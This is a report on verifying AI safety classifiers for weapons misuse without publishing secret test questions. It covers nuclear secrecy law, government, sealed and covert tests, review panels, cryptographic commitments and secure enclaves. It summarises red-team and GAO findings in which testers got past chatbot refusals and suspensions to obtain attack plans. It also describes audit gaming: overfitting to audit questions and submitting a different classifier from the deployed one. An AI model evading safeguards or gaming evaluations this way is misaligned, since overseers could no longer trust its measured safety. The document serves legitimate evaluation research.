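Foreign evaluators face a further obstacle because the President must authorise sharing Restricted Data with another country, under a formal agreement for cooperation. A testing institute in an allied country therefore can't get the questions just by showing that its own government trusts its staff.

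### Information that is controlled but unclassified

Some unclassified nuclear information is still restricted, and the best-known category is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, or UCNI. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* allows the Secretary of Energy to restrict certain details about nuclear facilities, their security, and weapon designs that the government has already declassified. The Secretary must first find that unauthorised release could significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage, and must apply the minimum restrictions needed. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $100,000, and criminal penalties are also possible.

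A fact about a weapon can therefore be declassified without becoming public. UCNI would still be much easier for a checker to get than Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access limitations* provides for routine access and for limited access, which a senior official can grant. Under the Code's definitions (2013), limited access is for people who don't qualify for routine access, and it covers only specific information. NNSA could in principle use limited access to show a set of test questions to an outside statistician.

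It is not known whether NNSA's list of risk indicators is UCNI. Anthropic writes only that NNSA developed the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company, which is consistent with UCNI and with other controlled categories. The category would determine whether Anthropic may show the list to an auditor or another developer, and what would happen if it did so without permission.

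A list of warning signs can be unclassified even when the information it points to is secret. A publicly available US booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, helps readers recognise Restricted Data that nobody has marked. The booklet states that it isn't a classification guide. A checker could borrow topics from it. But because it was made to help people find documents that need review, a classifier built on it would probably flag many harmless conversations.

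### Writing a question

A question can itself contain a secret. For example, someone who asks why a certain component has to be made of a particular alloy reveals which alloy it is. More realistic concerning questions tend to include more of this background.

Part 1045 applies to anyone, including a company, who produces material that might contain Restricted Data, so it covers synthetic prompts as well as government documents. Someone with the right training has to review such material even if it will stay private, and the Energy Department has to review it before publication. Anthropic avoided much of this by starting from NNSA's example prompts, which its staff were allowed to read.

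Generating many prompt variants can produce classified information from unclassified facts. Under what the Code of Federal Regulations calls association, two unclassified facts can become classified when combined in a particular way. One of 300 model-written prompts might contain such a combination. Under compilation, a large collection of unclassified items can become classified because of how the items were selected or arranged, or how complete the collection is. Even if each of the 300 prompts is harmless alone, the whole set might show which parts of weapon design the government worries about most.

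Compilation also makes partial release harder. Reviewers often mark a classified document paragraph by paragraph, so that others can see which parts are secret. They never do this for a document classified by compilation, because the combination is classified rather than any single paragraph. If a checker asked NNSA for only the harmless prompts from such a set, the agency would have to make a new selection and review it.

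### How a label can disclose a secret

A cleared expert can disclose a secret without naming it, just by labeling test prompts. Suppose sixteen alloys could plausibly serve for some weapon part, and only one does. A tester writes four prompts, each naming a different group of eight alloys, and the expert marks a prompt as concerning only if the right alloy is among the eight. If the tester chooses the groups well, the four labels identify the alloy, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁴, or 16, possibilities.

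An expert can prevent this by labelling all four prompts as concerning, since each asks about a weapon part. These labels reveal nothing about the alloy, but someone without a clearance could have supplied them. Anyone designing a test for a nuclear classifier therefore faces a trade-off, because the labels that depend on classified knowledge are the most valuable and also the most likely to disclose it.

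The classifier can also reveal the same information to the public. If a vendor trained it on the more precise labels, an attacker could type in the sixteen alloys one at a time and see which one it blocked. This makes NNSA's decision to share a list written at a lower classification level sensible, but the classifier probably recognises broad topics better than decisive details as a result.

The government applies similar reasoning to published material. Under the "no comment" rule in Part 1045, a person with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of information in the open literature that is, or that they suspect is, Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's revised *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) added an explanation that commenting can further damage national security. The department's *Classification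 Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014), a staff briefing on the policy, says that a comment can draw attention to the information or confirm that it is classified or correct.

The rule is narrower than its nickname suggests. It binds people with access to classified information, so an uncleared physicist can discuss a published weapon diagram without breaking it. It also concerns the open literature, so its wording doesn't obviously cover an NNSA expert who privately labels a prompt that Anthropic wrote. It would matter much more if a university published its own nuclear test questions and asked NNSA to correct the labels. An expert who said a question was more dangerous than its author realised could be confirming that a detail in it was correct.

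The expert might argue that the label "concerning" describes a topic and doesn't confirm any fact. That seems reasonable for a broad question, but much less so if changing a single number in the question changes the label. The Department of Energy's page for *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2015) describes the bulletin as clarifying which circumstances count as comment, so cleared staff can consult it before they answer.

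The rule also affects the dispute over whether the classifier is needed. Under Part 1045, information in the open literature may still be classified, and an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify it. Public web pages used to train a model may therefore include some Restricted Data. This weakens one premise of Heidy Khlaaf's objection that Claude can't reveal nuclear secrets if it never had access to them, though it doesn't show that Claude learned anything useful. A cleared expert who knew of an accurate document online couldn't settle the matter by publicly pointing to it.

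### Running the classifier and reporting the score

Sending a question that contains Restricted Data to a vendor's ordinary servers could expose the data to people without clearances. The rules cover electronic data in transit as well as paper, and the question might also end up in logs and backups. The government can instead bring the classifier into a secure facility, as it did with Claude for the red-teaming. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, Axios reported.

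Testing inside a secure facility protects the questions but makes it harder to know whether the result applies to the live classifier. The facility has a copy, which may lack the account signals and other software around the live version. Vendors also retrain their classifiers, sometimes within weeks, so testers need a reliable way to identify the version they tested, and someone has to repeat the test when that version changes. Secure enclaves, which hide data even from a machine's operator, might one day allow a test on the vendor's own hardware, but the government would have to accept that protection as adequate.

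The overall score is much easier to share than the questions. In the reconstructed nuclear test, the classifier missed 12 of 231 concerning prompts. There are about 36 billion billion ways to choose 12 prompts from 231, so someone who knows only the two totals learns almost nothing about which prompts got through. A detailed breakdown could reveal more. If the public results showed that the classifier had missed all three questions on a named subject, an attacker would know to try that subject first.

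Under Part 1045, secret material should go in a classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much information as possible. NNSA could publish a short report with the counts, the classifier version and the threshold, and put the questions and a list of the misses in the addendum. A cleared reviewer could check the report against the addendum, and everyone else could still check the arithmetic.

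The regulations also forbid using Restricted Data classification to hide violations of law or administrative errors, or to save a person or organisation from embarrassment. A poor score therefore could not be classified just because it would embarrass Anthropic or NNSA. But outsiders can't easily enforce this rule, because they don't know what a withheld result contains. A company can also keep its results private even when they aren't classified.

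### What the rules add and what they prevent

The best argument for testing under these rules is that they give a vendor access to expertise it can't hire or build. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, told Axios that her agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Because the rules carry legal penalties, the government can also share material more safely than it could under an ordinary promise of confidentiality.

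Secure storage also keeps the questions off websites where AI companies collect training data, so a secret test can stay useful for years. The published nuclear test gained little from this, because Anthropic itself generated the prompts.

But the rules also prevent most of the ways scientists find each other's mistakes. An uncleared researcher can't rerun a test that contains Restricted Data, or publish a list of its doubtful labels. Critics can question the sample size or the statistics, as the earlier sections have done, but they can't point out that a particular question has the wrong answer. If several cleared experts share a mistaken assumption, perhaps because they trained in the same laboratories, nobody outside their circle can notice it.

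Part 1045 allows challenges to classification, but they are of limited help to a checker. Anyone with access who believes that information is wrongly classified is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. The agency must give an initial response within 60 days, and the person can appeal if it hasn't responded within 180 days. Members of the public can propose that the department declassify something, but they have to describe the information, which is difficult if they have never seen it. Both procedures deal with whether information should be secret, so neither gives anyone a way to argue that an expert mislabelled a test question or that a vendor's score is wrong.

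These limited rights may also lapse. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) adds expiry dates to many regulations, including Part 1045. The department can extend these dates by up to five years at a time. The new rule was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it. If Part 1045 lapsed, Restricted Data would remain secret, because the Act itself creates the category and requires clearance. The provisions at risk would include the public lists of subjects, the deadlines for challenges and the ban on using secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

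Secrecy law is a reason to keep the most sensitive questions from the public, but not to have only one team test the classifier. NNSA could ask a second cleared group that did not work on the indicator list to write its own questions and labels and test the deployed version. Outsiders would still have to trust the government, but they would no longer have to rely on a single set of experts and the vendor's own score. The Atomic Energy Act gives some support for this kind of openness because it requires the government to review Restricted Data continuously and determine what it can safely declassify.

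### Managed access in biology

Biology has no general equivalent of Restricted Data. Some biological research is classified, but a university scientist who discovers something dangerous about a virus doesn't create a legal secret by writing it down. Much of the hazardous information is already in journals. The people who hold the rest usually decide for themselves whom to trust with it, as OpenAI does with its biological threat scenarios.

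A 2025 paper in *Science* on the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders shows how this can work more formally. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues withheld some of their data and code from publication because it could help someone get a dangerous order past the screening. They placed this material, tiered by hazard, with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that manages access to it. Researchers who want access must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and those IBBIS approves sign an agreement on how they will use the material.

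A vendor could use a similar arrangement for a biology classifier. It could publish the counts and a few harmless examples, offer ordinary test questions to researchers with a good reason to see them, and keep the most dangerous questions and their labels in the highest tier. A toxicologist in another country could then find a wrong label without an American security clearance. She might still need permission to publish the question, but she could report how many labels she disagreed with.

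This system depends more on good judgment and good faith. An organisation like IBBIS can refuse a suspicious applicant or stop dealing with someone who breaks an agreement, but it can't retrieve a file that person has already copied. It also can't make a vendor deposit its test. A company with a weak classifier could decline, and unlike NNSA's partner in the nuclear test, it couldn't cite a secrecy law as the reason.

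## Outside tests that keep the questions secret

Someone other than the vendor can test a classifier without publishing the questions. Government specialists already test safeguards by agreement with vendors. A neutral body could keep a secret set of questions and run every vendor's software on it. Investigators can pose as ordinary customers, and a small panel can examine the vendor's own evidence in confidence. Readers don't see the questions in any of these cases, so they need to know who saw them and whether the same people collected the classifier's answers.

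### Government specialists testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI centre at NIST both test companies' safeguards. Their staff bring their own questions and methods of attack, and the company supplies the system. In a 2025 account of its work with both bodies, Anthropic wrote that it gave the testers prototypes before release, versions with different safeguards switched on, and direct access to classifier scores. The scores matter because they show testers whether a question landed just above the threshold or far beyond it, while a customer learns only that an answer was blocked.

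The testers found weaknesses that Anthropic then fixed, including one that led it to restructure its safeguards. The testing probably improved the classifiers, but Anthropic described the kinds of weakness and not how often the classifiers failed, so readers can't tell what share of dangerous questions they catch.

AISI has published how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, something vendors' recall figures leave out. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it reported finding one in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, though, the time rose from 10 minutes on one model to more than seven hours on another released six months later.

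The later model was probably harder to break, but two times are too little data to estimate how much harder with any precision. Suppose each time comes from a single attempt, and the testers have the same chance of success in every minute they work. If the two systems were equally strong, the chance that the later one would last at least r times as long as the earlier one would be 1/(1 + r), or about 2% for a ratio of 40. The 95% interval for the true ratio runs from barely above 1 to more than 1,500.

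In this kind of testing, the vendor decides how much access to give, and the government may decide not to publish the results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems under a NIST programme, with company representatives present. NIST never released the finished report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment.

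Cooperation doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the work either. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI published its own evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities. But key sections of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

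A government body can also be too involved in building a safeguard to test it independently. NNSA helped build Anthropic's nuclear classifier, so even if it had run the final test, it would have been partly assessing its own work.

### A sealed test in neutral hands

In a sequestered test, an outside body holds the questions and never shows them to the vendor. For years, NIST has run one for face recognition. Developers send NIST compiled software that follows a published interface. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see, including visa pictures and mugshots. It then publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

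NIST's method also deals with vendors choosing their own thresholds. For each program, NIST finds the threshold at which photos of two different people match at a fixed rate, such as once in a million comparisons. It then reports how often the program fails to match two photos of the same person at that threshold. A testing body could similarly set each screening classifier to flag 0.1% of the same benign conversations and report recall at that setting, which would make figures from Anthropic and OpenAI comparable. It would also need to report recall at the threshold each vendor uses in practice, because that threshold affects the public.

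Because NIST holds the photographs, it can investigate what developers have not reported. In a 2019 study of demographic effects, it found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A body with its own set of dangerous questions could likewise compare a classifier's recall in English and Arabic, or its false alarms for nurses and chemists.

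Copying the arrangement would be hard. Labelling the test questions would take expert judgement about whether, say, a question about an alloy is dangerous, whereas government records usually settle whether two photographs show the same person. Experts would also have to write most of the test, because there is no archive of genuine questions from people trying to build weapons comparable to the millions of face photographs that governments collect in their normal work.

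If two experts each spend 15 minutes on every question (an assumed figure), a set of 2,000 concerning questions takes 1,000 hours, which is a lot but not unreasonable. A set of that size would measure a recall of about 95% to within one percentage point. It would also reduce the advantage a vendor gets from submitting many versions and advertising the best. With ten equally good versions whose true recall is 92%, the highest-scoring one would score about 0.9 points too high on 2,000 questions, compared with nearly three points on a set the size of Anthropic's. NIST also reduces this advantage by limiting how often developers can submit.

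The software is a harder problem. A face recognition program can run by itself on someone else's computer. But the first-stage probe in Anthropic's production system can't work without the chatbot whose activations it reads. To test the whole chain, the neutral body would need a copy of the model, which is probably the last thing a vendor would hand over. If the body sent its questions to the vendor's servers instead, the vendor could record them, and the test would be good for only one use. There are three ways around this:

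- The body could test only the parts of the system that read plain text.
- Its staff could run the full system on an isolated machine at the vendor's premises.
- The vendor could use hardware that hides the questions even from the machine's operator.

Testing only the text classifier is the easiest, but it leaves out the stage that every conversation passes through first.

The testing body would need to be neutral and have permission to hold the material. For nuclear questions, clearance rules leave few candidates outside the government. A biology test could draw on an organisation like IBBIS, which already manages access to hazardous data.

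Even a well-run sealed test measures only what the vendor submits. The vendor could submit a slower, more careful classifier than the one it runs for customers. It could also submit the right classifier but have a fault in the surrounding software, like the one Sharma and colleagues described.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

Investigators who use ordinary accounts avoid this problem because they test what customers get. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has long done covert work. *Investigative Operations*, a 2007 GAO document, argues that covert tests give Congress evidence of how agencies perform under "live" conditions. GAO investigators brief the tested agency afterwards and may suggest fixes.

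GAO has now applied the approach to AI companies, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. According to *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO staff tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms as of April 2026. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. The report is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November.

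All four platforms produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every test by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them. GAO checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that one of the devices would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

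The plans also had mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one proposed date didn't match a scheduled event, and some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO called the plans "largely viable". It changed some checks for safety, didn't try every instruction, and assessed whether the information could assist planning, not whether a real attack would succeed.

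GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and didn't disclose which platform produced which result. That is sensible, but it means GAO's readers, like Anthropic's, can't check the results for themselves. Even the companies may not have enough information to do so. In a letter that Scripps News quotes in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share so that Anthropic could reproduce the results.

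#### What the companies disputed

Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't measured what people could do without a chatbot, so it couldn't show how much the AI had added. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The objection is a good one for judging how much danger chatbots create, but it matters less for checking safeguards, because a product that gives out material its own rules prohibit has failed even if the same material is in a library.

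It is harder to dismiss OpenAI's complaint that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and other sources. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers but also drew on outside sources and their own experience. A good plan could therefore owe a lot to the investigators. GAO pointed to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

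SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that the paid US accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. If a vendor applies looser checks to such accounts, GAO's results may not hold for other accounts, though they would still hold for an attacker with a paid US account.

#### Failures without a failure rate

GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between platforms. GAO tested each platform once. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 100%, because a team that can defeat a product in only one attempt out of twenty still has a 5% chance of succeeding the first time.

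Recall is a different quantity again, as one company's review shows. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) covers an interview in which Walsh said the company's representatives went through more than 300 of GAO's prompts. They told the agency that about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful, he said. FedScoop doesn't name the company, but it was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses and judged that three fell short of its policies.

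If so, the product correctly turned away about 217 requests and wrongly answered three. Its recall would be 98.6%, better than the 94.8% Anthropic reported for its nuclear classifier. Yet GAO still got what it wanted. This calculation relies on OpenAI's own labels, and GAO might well count more than three failures. But it shows that a system with excellent recall on single requests can fail to stop someone who keeps trying for an afternoon.

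Like any test through the public product, the study also can't isolate a classifier's performance. Two platforms removed parts of the chat history after the investigators had received them, and GAO couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. GAO didn't test nuclear, biological or chemical questions, so the study provides no direct evidence about the classifiers for those subjects.

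#### OpenAI's replay

After the tests, OpenAI ran the prompts that had produced the 325 responses through a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the new model gave more refusals and safer alternatives overall, and that it refused the prompts that had produced the three substandard responses. GAO did not verify these claims.

Even if the replay is accurate, it is an easier test than the original. GAO's investigators wrote each prompt after seeing how the older model had answered the last one, so against GPT-6 Astra they would have seen different refusals and tried different prompts. A replay can show that the old attacks no longer work, but testing for new ones takes new investigators with another 12 hours.

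Jailbreak resistance can also get worse between versions. thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for the next models in the series, in which OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted their refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. A good result for GPT-6 Astra therefore can't replace a test of its successors.

### Confidential review and weaker claims

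A panel can examine a vendor's evidence in confidence, without running a new test. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a version of this for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They want authors who claim that an advanced model is safe enough to list each claim, say exactly which system they tested, and choose one of three levels of disclosure. Authors who disclose less would have to limit their conclusions accordingly.

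At the public tier, authors release the prompts, code, marking rules and version identifiers, with enough instructions for anyone to rerun the test, and their claim counts as having full empirical support. The controlled tier is for material that is too dangerous to publish but that a confidential panel or an approved auditor can inspect. For this tier, authors publish a summary and justify what they left out, and their claim counts as having "strong but qualified" support.

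The restricted tier is for evidence that even a confidential panel can't see. Authors have to explain why the panel can't see it, and may mention the result only as context. They can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

For weapons-related material, the panel would have five to seven members, mostly academics without ties to AI companies and staff of national AI safety institutes. They would get the full prompt set, the score for each prompt and instructions for accessing the tested version, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. In an invented example, the panel accepts a claim based on 2,400 prompts but notes that the AI model's marks differed from those of human markers on about 8% of a sample. An error rate that high in the nuclear test's labels would exceed the 5.2% miss rate, so one sentence from such a panel could change how people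 read the headline figure.

#### The nuclear figure under the three tiers

The proposal covers conference papers and excludes scores that authors merely describe. Anthropic published its nuclear result on its own site, so the rules wouldn't have applied to it. The tiers are still useful for sorting the conclusions people draw from the figure, and the classification below applies the proposal's rules to four of them. Readers may draw the last conclusion, but Anthropic hasn't stated it in those words.

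| Claim | What outsiders lack | Best tier within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flagged 94.8% of concerning test prompts | Prompts, labels, threshold and classifier version | Controlled |
| It won't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions | Benign prompts and their number | Public, if NNSA clears the prompts and Anthropic lets outsiders run the classifier |
| It works well on live traffic | Flag counts and users' conversations | Controlled |
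| It is an adequate safeguard against nuclear misuse | NNSA's red-teaming findings | Restricted, unless a cleared panel can read them |

As published, the 94.8% figure doesn't meet the requirements of any tier. It fails the public tier because nobody can rerun the test. NNSA's review looks a bit like controlled disclosure, but the proposal requires independent reviewers and a public statement of what they examined, and Anthropic's account of the nuclear test provides neither.

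Anthropic also could not choose the restricted tier without explaining why confidential review is impossible. Its staff wrote and read the prompts, so an outside panel could presumably read them too, with NNSA's permission. Until a panel does, the figure deserves about as much weight as a restricted claim. It is useful background on how the project went, but too weak to support a decision that depends on the classifier working.

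The proposal's obvious weakness is that vendors can ignore it. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that refusing even confidential review is itself informative. The incentive to seek peer review may work for research papers, but it seems weaker for product announcements, since Anthropic's nuclear figure got wide press coverage without any peer review.

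Speed is another problem. The authors estimate 40 to 60 panel hours per submission and would start with at most five papers per conference cycle, while Anthropic revised its Fable 5 biology classifier within weeks. They acknowledge that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review. Their remedies include fixed terms, access logs and a rule that reviewers step aside if they have recently worked with a submission's authors. That last rule might leave very few reviewers for nuclear weapons, where clearance shrinks the pool further.

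A panel can also miss what the vendor didn't give it. If the vendor scored ten versions but handed over the records for only one, the reviewers would find nothing wrong with the arithmetic.

### Choosing between the four

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Repeatability | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test by agreement | Moderate, since the vendor controls access | High, including classified knowledge | Good for the testers, poor for anyone else | Specific weaknesses and the effort needed to find them |
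| Sealed test by a neutral body | High, if the body writes its own questions | Depends on who writes and labels them | High, until the questions leak | Recall and false positive rate of the submitted version |
| Covert test | High, with no consent needed | Varies, though outside experts can check the answers | Low, because products change and testers improvise | Whether a live product can fail |
| Confidential review | Moderate, given the small pool of reviewers | High, if the right people are eligible | Moderate, if the panel keeps the records and the version | Whether the vendor's evidence supports its claim |

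Only the sealed test would produce a recall figure that readers could compare between vendors, and nobody is known to run one for dangerous questions. Its main weakness is that the submitted version may differ from the live one. A covert test could help detect this. The neutral body could retire 100 questions after each round and send them to the public product through ordinary accounts. If the submitted classifier had flagged 95 of them but the product answered 30, the vendor would have to explain the difference.

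## Proving a score without revealing the questions or the classifier

A sealed test normally requires either the vendor to hand over its classifier or the testing body to hand over its questions. Cryptography and specialised hardware can reduce how much each side gives away. The testing body can fix the questions in advance, both sides can run the test on a machine that neither can look inside, and the vendor can prove that it calculated the score correctly.

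### Fixing the questions and labels

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces hashes of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose a tester writes a question about how hospitals store medical isotopes. She puts the question, the label "benign" and a long random number in a file, and publishes the file's hash on Monday. On Tuesday the classifier flags the question, which counts as a false positive. If she then changed the label to "concerning" to make the classifier look better, the file would no longer match Monday's hash, and anyone she later showed the file to could detect the change.

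The random number keeps the label secret. Without it, someone who guessed the wording could make one file with each label, hash both and see which hash matched. With a 128-bit random number, they would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ numbers for each label, which no computer can do. Cryptographers call this kind of promise a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives its two requirements as binding (nobody can change the content afterwards) and hiding (the commitment reveals nothing about the content).

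If the tester commits to each question separately, she can reveal a few and keep the rest secret. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) uses this to let an auditor check a secret test set by picking random questions, which are the only ones the tester reveals. If 5% of the set were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 100 random questions would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. By the same formula, 59 clean questions are enough for 95% confidence that under 5% of the set is faulty. That is only moderately reassuring for a test like Anthropic's, where the reported miss rate was also about 5%.

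The tester could still show the auditor a good set and run the test on another. To prevent this, the program that runs the test has to check the questions against the published hashes. She could also commit to ten sets and report only the one with the most favorable score, so the hashes should go in a public log where others can count them.

The vendor should also commit to its classifier before it sees any questions. Otherwise it could train a model to do well on those questions alone, as Luck and colleagues did. They took the audit questions and their correct labels, added slightly altered copies of each question with the same label, and trained a model on the result. One such model scored over 99% on the audit questions but under 30% on fresh ones from the same source. A cryptographic proof of the 99% score would still have been valid. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined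 were at least partly open to this kind of attack.

Anthropic could also have used a commitment to answer one of the main questions about the nuclear test, whether it had tuned the classifier on the final prompts. Publishing a hash of the finished classifier and its threshold before anyone wrote those prompts would have ruled this out. It would have taken minutes and revealed nothing about weapons.

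### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tester and a model's owner can use an enclave to run a test without seeing each other's material. Its authors come from Google, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and OpenMined, which develops the PySyft software they used.

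The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. An operator who removed the memory would find only encrypted data.

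Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave copies the questions and sends them out. Each side therefore needs to know exactly what software is running before it uploads anything. It finds out through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before handing control to it, from the firmware up to the test program.
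2. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number from the user and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number proves that the statement is new. Only that enclave can read data encrypted with the public key.
3. The user compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the source code is public, anyone can build the software and work out what the hashes should be. One honest person who gets a different result is enough to expose a substitution.
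4. If everything matches, the user encrypts the questions or the model and sends them in.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software are closed and nobody else can rebuild them. According to Trask and colleagues, an attacker could defeat the protection only if the cloud provider and the manufacturer worked together.

The model's owner may also not want the tester to read its code. Trask and colleagues let the owner black out parts of the code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Since none of those functions can send data out of the enclave, the tester can approve the code without reading all of it.

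### The Gemini pilot

The team tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, using prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. Google sent in the model and AVERI sent in the encrypted prompts. AVERI then decrypted the answers, and its staff judged them. Singapore's institute did a separate run with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

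The paper doesn't report safety scores for either run or the number of prompts the testers used. It is evidence that separate organisations can arrange such a test, but readers can't use it to judge how safe Gemini is.

The paper reports several gaps. Gemini's software included proprietary parts, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Outsiders also can't exactly rebuild the operating system Google used, because each build includes private signing keys. The team relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

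Each of the three gaps meant AVERI had to trust Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the enclave was meant to make trust in Google unnecessary, and in the pilot it did so only in part. A tester with more dangerous questions could reasonably ask for a cloud provider and an attestation service independent of the vendor.

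Trask and colleagues name legal agreements, code review and coordination between people as the bottleneck, rather than computing power. Citing Nvidia, they put the extra computation at under 5%. Progress so far includes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, in which OpenMined tested GPT-2, a small and by then very old model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

A screening classifier would be simpler to test this way than a chatbot. Its output is a flag or a score, so a program can count the mistakes inside the enclave and nobody has to read long answers. A classifier that reads plain text may also fit on one chip, while Trask and colleagues expect the largest chatbots to need clusters of chips. Anthropic's first-stage probe would still be hard to test this way, because the chatbot would have to go into the enclave with it.

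### What an enclave test costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with a public record of the result. The auditor uploads encrypted questions and scoring code, and the developer uploads an encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and releases a single combined result. It also signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. A user can later connect to an enclave that loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log.

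A prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU (the type of chip that normally runs language models). It used the open model Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits (with its numbers stored less precisely) to fit the available memory. The test used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge test accuracy | Toxic answers |
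|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure is right, but the second seems to be the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU's. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in the table.

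Even this is affordable for a classifier test. A test of 2,000 questions, at an assumed 500 tokens each, uses a million tokens. At the prototype's rates, it would cost $58 and take a little over six days.

The loss of precision is more worrying. The quantised model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than the 16-bit version, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once. If a vendor shrinks its classifier to fit an enclave, the score applies only to the smaller version. The enclave can certify that the smaller version came from the full one, but not that both make the same mistakes.

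Newer enclaves with GPUs mostly avoid this problem. Rajore and colleagues ran BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on an H100. Each item took 1.61 milliseconds with the enclave protection and 1.37 without it. For Llama-2 7B, a much larger model, the protection added only about 1%.

Enclaves can fail, however. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on them, including some that give a chip false information about where its memory is. An attestation shows which version of the software is running, so users can refuse one with a known flaw, but that doesn't protect questions that have already leaked. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different makers so that readers can choose which to trust, but they acknowledge that this adds places where the secrets could escape. The extra assurance may be worth that risk for ordinary benchmarks,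 but for weapons questions it is probably better to use one well-chosen machine than several.

### Testing without trusted hardware

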